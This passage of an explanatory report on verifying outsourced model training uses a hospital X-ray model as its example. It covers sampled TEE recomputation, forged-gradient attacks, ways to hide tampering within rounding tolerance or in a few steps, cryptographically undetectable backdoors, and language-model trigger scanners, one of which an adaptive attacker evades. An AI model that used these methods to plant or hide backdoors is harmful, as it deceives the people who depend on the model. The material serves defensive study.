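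One change can also degrade a model, but the evidence is much stronger for finished models than for models in training. A single flip in each of five finished image classifiers reduced their accuracy to roughly zero. During training, the random-fault experiments suggest that later honest updates usually undo the damage from a bad update in the middle of a run. An attacker who wants lasting damage would have to corrupt an update near the end of training or keep interfering.

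The most serious thing an attacker can do is plant a chosen behaviour, because the model can still pass the hospital's tests. In the 2018 experiments, one corrupted update was enough to do this under plain averaging. The random-fault experiments included nothing like this, so their reassuring results don't carry over to a deliberate attack.

Clipping each worker's update can raise the number of malicious updates an attacker needs from one to dozens, which makes the attack much harder for a single dishonest participant. Clipping protects the hospital less on a rented machine without a TEE, because one administrator may be able to alter the updates from every GPU.

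## Checking outsourced training by recomputing a sample of steps

An administrator who alters the updates from every GPU goes undetected only if nobody checks them. A TEE on the main processor can check the training with much less computation than a full rerun, which was described in Premise 5 as the only sure check. An untrusted GPU does the heavy computation, and the TEE then either tests the results with a mathematical shortcut or recomputes a random sample of the steps. The GPU doesn't need its own TEE, so this also works on older hardware.

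### Checking a matrix product without recomputing it

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications of numbers. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product with far fewer. Slalom, the masking design for inference described in Mo and colleagues' survey, uses his method to check the GPU's results.

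Suppose the enclave asks the GPU to multiply A by B, and the GPU returns C. The enclave then does the following:

1. It draws a random vector *r* with *n* entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It multiplies B by *r*, and then A by the result, which gives A(B*r*).
3. It multiplies C by *r*.
4. If the two results differ, it rejects C. Otherwise it repeats the test with a new *r*, and accepts C after *k* rounds.

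A correct C always passes because A(B*r*) equals (AB)*r*, but a wrong C sometimes passes too. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the administrator changes the 50 to 51. With *r* = (0, 1), the enclave gets (22, 50) from A(B*r*) and (22, 51) from C*r*, so it rejects C. With *r* = (1, 0), it gets (19, 43) both times and misses the error. The enclave detects this error with two of the four possible vectors.

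A wrong product passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2. An error in one entry of C affects the test only if *r* has a 1 in that entry's column. Other errors in the same row might cancel it, but whatever their sum, at most one of the two possible values in *r* for that column, 0 or 1, makes the row's total error zero. The probability of passing *k* rounds is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.

Each round takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or 3*n*² multiplications of numbers. For *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 20 rounds, the enclave does 6 billion multiplications, about 1/167 of the 1 trillion needed for the full product. Its chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most one in a million. Drawing the entries of *r* from 1,024 possible values instead of two would give the same assurance in two rounds.

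This check saves more work during inference than during training. Suppose a layer multiplies a batch of 32 inputs by a weight matrix W with 10,000 rows and columns, which takes 3.2 billion multiplications. One round of the check needs 100 million for W*r* and only 640,000 for the rest. During inference W never changes, so the enclave can compute W*r* once, in advance, and then check each batch with 1/5,000 of the work. During training W changes at every step, so the enclave has to recompute W*r* each time, and the check takes about 1/32 of the work. The backward pass adds two more products per layer, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient passed back to the previous layer.

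Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, found that on one family of image models the shortcut made verification at most about twice as fast as full recomputation. This is far less than a factor of 32, presumably because the enclave still has to compute the parts of a training step that aren't matrix products. The shortcut also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas GPUs round their results.

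Reusing a prepared W*r* also means that *r* has to stay secret. An attacker who knew that *r* was (1, 1) could add 1 to one entry in a row of the GPU's answer and subtract 1 from its neighbour, and the test would still pass. If the enclave draws *r* after the GPU has sent its answer, learning *r* through a side channel wouldn't help the attacker.

### A random sample of training steps

Even this check is too slow to run on every step of a large training run, so the enclave can check only a sample of steps. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrustFL, a 2020 system for federated learning, uses a TEE to verify a sample of an untrusted GPU's work.

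In GOAT, an SGX enclave picks the starting parameters, the records in each batch and any random numbers that the layers need. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and returns a gradient. The enclave clips the gradient and updates the parameters itself, which takes little computation, and then decides at random whether to check the step. If so, it saves what it needs to repeat the step and queues the check while the GPU continues training. The enclave signs the finished model only if it has found no violation.

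The administrator doesn't know which steps the enclave will check. If it checks each step with probability *p*, it misses one altered step with probability 1 − *p*. The choices are independent, so it misses all of *M* altered steps with probability (1 − *p*)ᴹ, and the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ.

| Altered steps (*M*) | Caught when the enclave checks 1% of steps | Caught when it checks 10% |
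|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.99% |

A single altered step is the hardest to catch. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the enclave would have to recompute 95% of the steps, which takes almost as much computation as training the model. This is a problem because one corrupted update can be enough to plant a backdoor if nothing limits its size.

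Asvadishirehjini and colleagues deal with this by setting very low clipping limits (0.0001 for traffic signs and handwritten digits, 0.0005 for CIFAR-10). Backdoor attacks could still succeed under these limits, but only by corrupting many steps, which gives the enclave many chances to catch them. The number of checks needed then depends on the share of steps that the attacker alters. If it is 10%, the enclave needs 66 random checks to be 99.9% sure of finding an altered step, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million. If it is 0.1%, the enclave needs about 6,900 checks. In the hospital's run of 100,000 steps, these checks are 0.07% and 6.9% of the work.

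In tests, GOAT trained 2 to 20 times as fast as an enclave working alone and had a 99.9% chance of catching the backdoor attacks tried against it. An attack that needed fewer steps would be more likely to escape detection.

The enclave can also check some steps more often than others. Ge and colleagues suggest concentrating on the phases of training where an attack would achieve the most. At a rate of 1%, the hospital's enclave can check 1,000 steps. It could check all of the last 500 steps and 500 of the other 99,500, a rate of about 0.5% for those earlier steps. An administrator then couldn't plant a backdoor in the final step, and any earlier attempt would be followed by at least 500 correctly computed steps.

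A failed check must also stop the attacker from trying again. With 300 altered steps and a 1% sampling rate, a run has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so an attacker who could restart without a record of the failure would get a certificate after about 20 attempts on average. Ge and colleagues have the TEE store a failure flag that blocks later certificates, but this needs storage that the host can't roll back to an older state.

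GOAT doesn't keep the X-rays secret. Its enclave decrypts the training data and passes it to the GPU unencrypted, because Asvadishirehjini and colleagues designed the system for data that isn't sensitive, such as public photographs of traffic signs. The hospital would get strong evidence that the cloud company had trained the model correctly, but only by giving the company a copy of every X-ray. A similar audit couldn't protect confidentiality either, because recomputing a step can reveal that someone altered the gradient but not that someone copied an image. A small trusted device can check after the fact that a large untrusted one executed the training correctly, which is a real point in favour of calling integrity the easier guarantee.

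### Proving that a company added the noise it promised

In September 2026, Ge and colleagues applied sampled checking to differential privacy. Suppose the hospital gives its X-rays to a company that promises to train with differential privacy on its own GPUs. The noise this adds during training makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out and claim it was added. A regulator who sees only the finished model would have trouble detecting the omission.

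In each step, the company's GPU computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, clips each one to a maximum length C, and averages the results. It sends only the average to a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The virtual machine first checks that the average is no longer than C (with a tiny allowance for rounding), because the average of vectors within that limit can't exceed it. Then, with a probability of 10%, it repeats the GPU's whole calculation. It also generates the noise, adds it, and updates the official copy of the parameters.

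The GPU needs the new parameters for the next step. Sending them back every time would be slow, so the virtual machine sends the short seed from which it generated the noise, and the GPU makes the same update to its own copy. The GPU gets the seed only after it has committed to its gradient. If it had the seed earlier, it could send a gradient that partly cancelled the noise.

As in GOAT, the checks wait in a queue while training continues, and the company gets its certificate only after every queued check has passed. The researchers tested the system by fine-tuning two sizes each of the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the time for one pass through the data in four of the eight tests.

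| Model and task | GPU alone | GPU with 10% of steps checked | Everything in the CPU's TEE (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, restaurant descriptions | 302 s | 315 s (+4.4%) | 2,549 s |
| GPT-2 Small, sentences from facts | 109 s | 115 s (+5.6%) | 1,001 s |
| RoBERTa Large, duplicate questions | 1,724 s | 1,911 s (+10.8%) | 15,590 s |
| RoBERTa Base, logical inference | 632 s | 726 s (+14.9%) | 5,023 s |

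Across all eight, checking added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time. Ge and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from five steps, that training entirely inside the CPU's TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU.

Those ratios explain why rechecking 10% of the steps hardly delays training. If the TEE takes 8.5 times as long as the GPU over a step, it can recheck one step in ten in about 85% of the time the GPU needs for all ten, so the checks can run alongside the training. At 15%, the TEE would need about 1.3 times as long as the GPU and would hold up the training. The measured slowdown at that rate was between 11.7% and 30.2%.

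The hospital's model might be harder to check than these. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the TEE was about 20 times slower than the GPU, so the researchers checked a smaller share of the steps. Checking 2% added 13% to the training time and gives a 64% chance of catching at least one of 50 altered steps. Checking 5% added 31% and gives a 92% chance.

### What fifty forged steps can achieve

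A company that wants a better model than its privacy promise allows can try to manipulate the certified training run. In the attack that Ge and colleagues tested, the company secretly trains a second model without noise. On chosen steps, it replaces the real gradient with one that moves the certified model towards the secret one, and sends that to the virtual machine. The virtual machine still limits the gradient's length and adds noise, but it accepts the forged gradient unless it happens to check that step.

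The researchers tried three ways of choosing the target and let the attacker pick favourable moments to forge steps. Forging 50 steps, less than 1% of the run in the language-model tests, gained under one point on five of the six datasets and about 2.3 points on the sixth, a set of shopping records. The cheating company would still have been far from its goal. On one task, the small GPT-2 scored 34.6 with honest differential privacy, at most 35.3 with forged steps, and 46.8 without privacy protection.

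Forging more steps can raise accuracy when the privacy setting is loose. With 120 of 5,000 steps forged, CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly changed at ε = 2 or ε = 4, but it rose from 72.2% to 85.4% at ε = 8. Recomputing 2% of the steps would catch that attack about 91% of the time.

These attacks are all meant to improve the model. Somebody who wants to ruin the hospital's model or plant a backdoor in it may need fewer steps. Ge and colleagues tested no such attack, so their threshold of 50 is weak evidence about sabotage.

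Nor does it say much about the privacy guarantee itself, for which their theoretical bound is much worse. If the original training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, and the company forges *M* of *T* steps on a dataset of *N* records, the guarantee weakens to roughly

ε′ ≈ ε √(1 + (*M*/*T*)(4*N*² − 1)).

The *N*² appears because a forged gradient can depend entirely on one person. When the gradient is computed honestly over a batch of 256 records, one patient's record shifts the average by at most C/256, or about 0.004 C, and the noise in any one direction is typically 0.0025 C in these tests. A dishonest GPU could send one vector of length C if a certain patient is in the dataset and the opposite vector if not. The two vectors differ by 2C, and noise of 0.0025 C is far too small to hide that difference.

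Ge and colleagues write that the worst-case factor can reach hundreds, but their own settings give much larger factors. With 50 forged steps, the formula multiplies ε by about 3,400 for their smallest language dataset and by about 45,000 for their largest. Even one forged step multiplies it by about 480 on the smallest dataset. That would turn a promised ε of 2 into 960, which is too large to provide any meaningful privacy guarantee.

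They reply that a company has no commercial reason to use forged steps to expose one person. Their membership inference attacks on image and shopping models steered by up to 60 forged steps found no measurable extra leakage. On the shopping records, one attack had an AUC of 0.52 against both the honest and the steered models, and 0.62 against a model trained without differential privacy. That seems a fair defence in practice, since a company that already holds the X-rays has easier ways to leak one. But differential privacy's formal guarantee, which is a confidentiality guarantee, depends here on the execution integrity of every step, and checking a sample of steps can't ensure that.

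### Rounding differences as cover for cheating

The check has to allow for some difference between the TEE's result and the GPU's. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first makes the total 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs and ordinary processors add in different orders, so a check that required an exact match would reject honest runs.

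So the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker who controls the GPU can hide small changes among them. Most honest steps in the tests differed very little, but a few differed about ten times as much, often because one record's gradient was almost exactly at the clipping limit. A tolerance loose enough to accept those rare steps would let an attacker alter every step slightly, while a stricter one would reject honest runs. For RoBERTa, the loose tolerance would be about 0.012 C per step. Over 14,210 steps, that adds up to the length of nearly 170 fully forged gradients, even if the TEE checked every step.

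Ge and colleagues limit the total as well as the size of each difference. Their settings for RoBERTa work like this:

- If a checked step differs by no more than 0.0016 C, the TEE accepts it but adds the difference to a running total. It stops the run when the total passes 0.088 C.
- If a step differs by more, the TEE repeats the calculation with more precise numbers. It accepts the step if the GPU's gradient is within about 0.012 C of the new result, but it allows this only 25 times.
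- If the difference is still larger, it stops the run.

An attacker who shifts every gradient by 0.0016 C reaches the limit on the running total after 55 checked steps. If 10% of steps are checked, that happens about 550 steps into the run.

The attacker doesn't know which steps count towards the limits, so the researchers could prove a bound on the whole run. An attacker has at most a 5% chance of passing while hiding more than 5.5 C in the RoBERTa runs, 9.5 C for GPT-2 or 2.5 C for CIFAR-10. Rounding therefore lets an attacker hide the equivalent of roughly three to ten forged steps. If it hid ten, the chance of catching an attack equivalent to 40 forged steps would still be 95.8%, down from 98.5%.

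The limits are based on honest runs on a particular combination of GPU and processor, and a new GPU family needs new limits. Badly chosen limits would make honest runs fail but would not weaken the bound on cheating. It is less certain how often honest runs will fail, because the researchers tested only one new run after fixing the settings, which passed easily, and their margin for GPT-2 was small.

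### Checking training without a TEE

These systems work only if their TEE is secure. An attacker who used one of the exploits for writing into AMD's confidential virtual machines could turn the checks off. Other methods try to work without trusted hardware.

In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer logs regular checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier repeats some stretches of the run and compares the results with the log. For the language model with 7 billion parameters, the full-precision copy of the parameters and Adam's two averages take 84 GB, so a checkpoint every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run would fill 84 TB. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) calls the method impractical at scale because of the log's size. Akgül and colleagues describe later work on trainers who cheat the audit by logging only part of the run or choosing flattering checkpoints.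 A verifier with different hardware also has to tolerate rounding differences, and a dishonest trainer can hide many small changes within that tolerance unless the verifier limits the total difference.

A statistical method that takes less computation uses the fact that a model briefly does better on data it was just trained on. If a checkpoint does unusually well on the batches the trainer claims to have used most recently, the claim is probably true. But Liu and Sharma point out that this doesn't show the trainer used nothing else. A company could train on all the declared X-rays plus a few hundred poisoned ones and still pass.

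Refereed recomputation uses two providers who don't trust each other. Both run the same training, and if their final models match, the hospital accepts the result. If the models differ, a referee looks for the first step on which the providers disagree. It compares their parameters halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough. The referee then repeats that step to see who was wrong.

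This catches even a single altered step, provided that one of the two providers is honest and the arithmetic is exactly reproducible. Exact reproducibility is realistic on identical hardware and software, since the healthy machines in Ma and colleagues' study of faulty chips produced identical results. But the hospital pays for the training twice and shows its X-rays to two companies.

Zero-knowledge proofs can verify training without a second provider or a TEE. The trainer produces a cryptographic proof that it carried out every step correctly, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the data. The main obstacle is the overhead, which Ge and colleagues say can exceed 1,000 times even for a model with 10 million parameters.

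Akgül and colleagues report more encouraging figures for LoRA fine-tuning. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and the final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify. At that speed, proving the hospital's 100,000 steps would take 19 to 36 days. Their system replaces some of the model's arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the fine-tuned models slightly worse at predicting text.

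### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, from September 2026, has the trainer's own machine check the run and publish a certificate. At each step, a program records short fingerprints of the parameters before and after the update, along with fingerprints of the optimizer state and the batch. A cryptographic hash of this record determines whether the program has to replay the step, so the trainer can't choose which steps are checked. A verifier can later read the certificate without repeating the training. A run that the trainer abandons counts as a failure.

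The program fingerprints the parameters with a method similar to Freivalds' check. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, replaying 1% of the steps made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

In the tests, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough training data to poison a model, but the researchers spread the changes evenly over the run. If 250 poisoned documents are in 250 different steps and 1% of steps are replayed, the detection formula gives a 92% chance of replaying at least one poisoned step. If the trainer packs the documents into five steps, the chance drops to 5%. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in so few steps would last.

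The proven guarantee is also much weaker than the test results. Because the random matrix is public, an attacker can look for a change that leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter more than a certain number of parameters. Suppose a change alters 11 of a model's 100 million parameters. When the program replays a step, it compares the fingerprints and one randomly chosen parameter, so it would detect the change in only about one step in 900 million. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, an attacker who optimized directly against the fingerprint never evaded it, perhaps because ordinary rounding makes a perfectly hidden change hard to produce. Another attacker may still succeed.

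The larger doubt is about the checking program, because it runs on a machine the trainer controls and is protected only by obfuscation, which makes the code very hard to understand or modify. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code or change it unnoticed. Researchers have extracted signing keys from hardware built to protect them, so this is a strong assumption to make about software alone. The formal proofs avoid it by requiring cryptographic evidence that the checking program ran correctly, but the figure of 1.19 comes from the obfuscated version.

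## Whether tampering can be found and undone after training

Suppose the hospital kept no record of the training steps, so it can't check them by rerunning them. It has only the finished model and a suspicion that the cloud company's administrator interfered with the run. An ordinary accuracy test would expose a ruined model but not a backdoor, so the hospital would have to examine the model itself.

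### What the weights can show

According to premise 5, nobody can tell a wrong weight from a right one by looking at it. Comparing the model with a second one trained without tampering doesn't help much. Suppose a small network computes h₁ = max(0, *x*) and h₂ = max(0, −*x*) and predicts 2h₁ + 5h₂. Another run might learn the two parts in the opposite order, with h₁ = max(0, −*x*), h₂ = max(0, *x*) and a prediction of 5h₁ + 2h₂. All four weights differ, but the networks give the same answer for every *x*. Two large networks trained without tampering usually differ in their answers too, because they start from different random weights and are trained on the data in a different order.

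A rerun is conclusive only if it repeats every random choice on the same kind of hardware and software. The hospital can't do this if it didn't keep the random seed. Even an exact match would not show that the data was correct, because the 300 false labels would produce the same bad model both times.

### Backdoors that an examiner cannot detect

For some models, cryptographers have proved that no practical examination can find tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input to get the answer it wants. In the hospital's case, it could alter a few pixels of any X-ray to change the answer from "pneumonia" to "healthy".

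They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. They prove separate results for an examiner who can only query the model and for one who can see inside it.

If the examiner can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. It adds a signature checker that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a digital signature. An ordinary X-ray practically never contains a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the output. The proof that this works assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An examiner who opened the model might notice the checker but could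 not find an input that triggers it.

The other result allows the examiner to see the architecture, every weight and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, including networks of this form:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the entries of *g*ᵢ and *x* in pairs and adds the products. Honest training draws the vectors *g*ᵢ at random from a Gaussian distribution, leaves them fixed, and learns only the weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the *g*ᵢ from a doctored distribution. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ by almost exactly a whole number plus a half. This reverses the sign of every cosine, so every term changes sign and so does the answer. For example, if the value in the inner brackets was 0.1, the cosine was 0.81, and a shift of 3.5 makes it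 −0.81.

To detect this, an examiner would have to tell the doctored vectors apart from ordinary Gaussian ones. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that this is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, a problem that underlies much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Under a different assumption, they prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

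Anyone who sees an X-ray before and after it is altered to trigger the cosine backdoor can get the key by subtracting one version from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool this model. The attacker therefore gains little from the backdoor, however well hidden it is.

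Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Every such network has pairs of distinct inputs that it treats as nearly identical, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker generates the random matrix in a way that reveals one such difference in advance, and can then add that difference to any input. If a million pixels are compressed to 100 numbers, their bound suggests, ignoring smaller factors, that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could tell a tampered model from an untampered one only about 1% better than by guessing.

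The result closest to the hospital's case is probably in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which aims to extend the 2022 approach to pre-trained image classifiers. An extension to language models uses a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

### Why the attacker's route matters

The attacks on cosine networks and on compressed inputs both require the attacker to control the random numbers. A proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would not stop them unless it also covered those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the randomness, that the trainer prove it drew the numbers correctly, or that several servers generate them together. Drawing the numbers inside a working TEE, from a source the host can't influence, would also prevent these attacks.

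An attacker outside the TEE can still poison the labels, but a backdoor planted this way is harder to hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if poisoned labels can teach a model to recognize a trigger, a defender can use the same training procedure to learn to recognize it, with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. If the rule for recognizing triggers is too hard to learn, poisoning can't teach it to the model either.

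Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the secret made the rule a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a hospital with only a finished model may not have. It also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimized against a secret key. Still, execution integrity does more than ensure correct arithmetic, because a TEE blocks the known ways of planting a cryptographically hidden backdoor by keeping the attacker away from the weights and the random numbers.

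### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The hospital might not need to detect a backdoor to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies of each input. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change.

More training may not remove the backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but never changes under gradient descent. The hospital would presumably notice that its fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

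*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method with a stronger guarantee. Suppose the correct answer is always 3*x*, and the model is right on most inputs but returns 0 for *x* = 4. The defender runs the model on 1.5 and 2.5 instead, gets 4.5 and 7.5, and adds them to get 12. Repeating this with other random splits and combining the results protects against an occasional bad answer. The attacker can't corrupt most of the points the defender might choose, because the model has to remain accurate on ordinary inputs. Noisy copies of an input, by contrast, all lie close to the original, so an attacker can corrupt all the inputs near it.

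The guarantee depends on the true relation between inputs and labels. The proofs cover relations close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. They probably don't cover the relation between an X-ray's pixels and pneumonia.

Methods for removing backdoors from language models have reportedly worked well without such proofs. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a model to reveal its trigger and then to respond harmlessly to it, which reduced attack success by an average of 73% across five kinds of backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) reports reducing attack success from 95–99% to less than 1% for triggers that included typos, repeated words and phrases. The researchers could measure these reductions because they had planted the triggers, but a hospital that doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether the removal worked.

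### Recent tests on language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how it works. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make the model repeat parts of its poisoned training data. It then picks out suspicious strings and tests whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. An approximate match can be enough, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor.

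According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

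Triggers based on meaning may be harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea of recovering triggers from memorized text, not the whole scanner.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method of looking for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model with the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and uses a few clean fine-tunes to learn which changes are normal. It then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the changed weights respond to it. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method found a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors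 tested in two small models.

This partly answers premise 5, because the base model and the clean fine-tunes provide the missing standard of comparison. But the hospital trained its model from scratch and has no trusted base model. The method also failed against an attacker who knew about it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on the signal the method looks for, and the method didn't identify the trigger in any of them. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't change.

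*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six language models using only their inputs and outputs. One method feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, and the other repeats the same prompt.

| Test | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
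| Khilar, ordinary attacker | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction for scale, 2 of 6 before it |
| Khilar, attacker who knows the method | 0 of 8 | Not applicable |
| Feeding answers back | 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |
| Repeating one prompt | 0.83% of attempts | 0 of 1,200 attempts on clean models |

The success and false-alarm rates for a single attempt are small, but they add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, feeding answers back 142 times would find a trigger in about 95% of backdoored models and raise a false alarm on about 21% of clean ones.

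*ToxScreen* (2026) gives the examiner less help, specifying the kind of harm the attacker wants but providing no clean model for comparison. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which seems to describe the same benchmark, found that some methods could flag poisoned models but none reliably exposed the backdoors. A search for triggers was likely to find jailbreaks instead, which work without a backdoor.

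Detectors' high scores on standard tests may also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual. A positive scan would give the hospital good reason to investigate, but the model could still have a backdoor if the scan found nothing.

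### Restarting a run and recalling a leak

Even without finding a backdoor, the hospital can discard the model and train another on hardware it trusts. It can't undo a leak. If the administrator copied the X-rays, the copies are on a disk the hospital doesn't control, so changing keys or deleting its own files won't affect them. The hospital may never learn about the copying. Similarly, the owner of a stolen model can train a better one but can't take back the stolen one.

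According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the usual repair after a hardware fault is to pause training, find the source and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The same approach works for deliberate tampering if the hospital knows when it happened. Suppose a run takes 60 days, the program saves a checkpoint at the end of each day, and the administrator alters the model on day 20. The last clean checkpoint is from the end of day 19.

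| When the hospital learns of the change | Days to repeat | Total training time |
|---|---|---|
| End of day 21 | 2 | 62 days |
| End of day 30 | 11 | 71 days |
| End of day 60 | 41 | 101 days |
| End of day 60, with no clean checkpoint | 60 | 120 days |

At worst, the clean checkpoint saves 19 days out of 60. If the hospital doesn't know when the tampering began, it could replay the run from the beginning and compare each day's result with the saved checkpoint, provided the runs are exactly reproducible. The first mismatch would appear on day 20, with 40 days still to go, so the hospital would save no time over a complete restart.

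The checkpoints, or at least their hashes, also have to be stored where the administrator can't change them. If somebody changed the labels before day 1, every checkpoint is affected, and the hospital has to correct the labels and restart training.

Retraining repairs the model but doesn't undo the harm the model has already caused. If clinics used it for a year before anyone noticed the backdoor, some patients may have gone home with untreated pneumonia. Being able to retrain is therefore most useful before the model's release.

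This is consistent with Mo and colleagues' claim that integrity is harder to guarantee. How hard it is to guarantee depends on how many ways an attacker can break it and how well the owner can rule them out. Which guarantee is worse to lose is a separate question that depends on the damage and how much of it the owner can repair. The hospital could reasonably conclude that integrity is harder to guarantee and still spend more to protect the X-rays, because it can retrain a model before release but can never take back a copied image.
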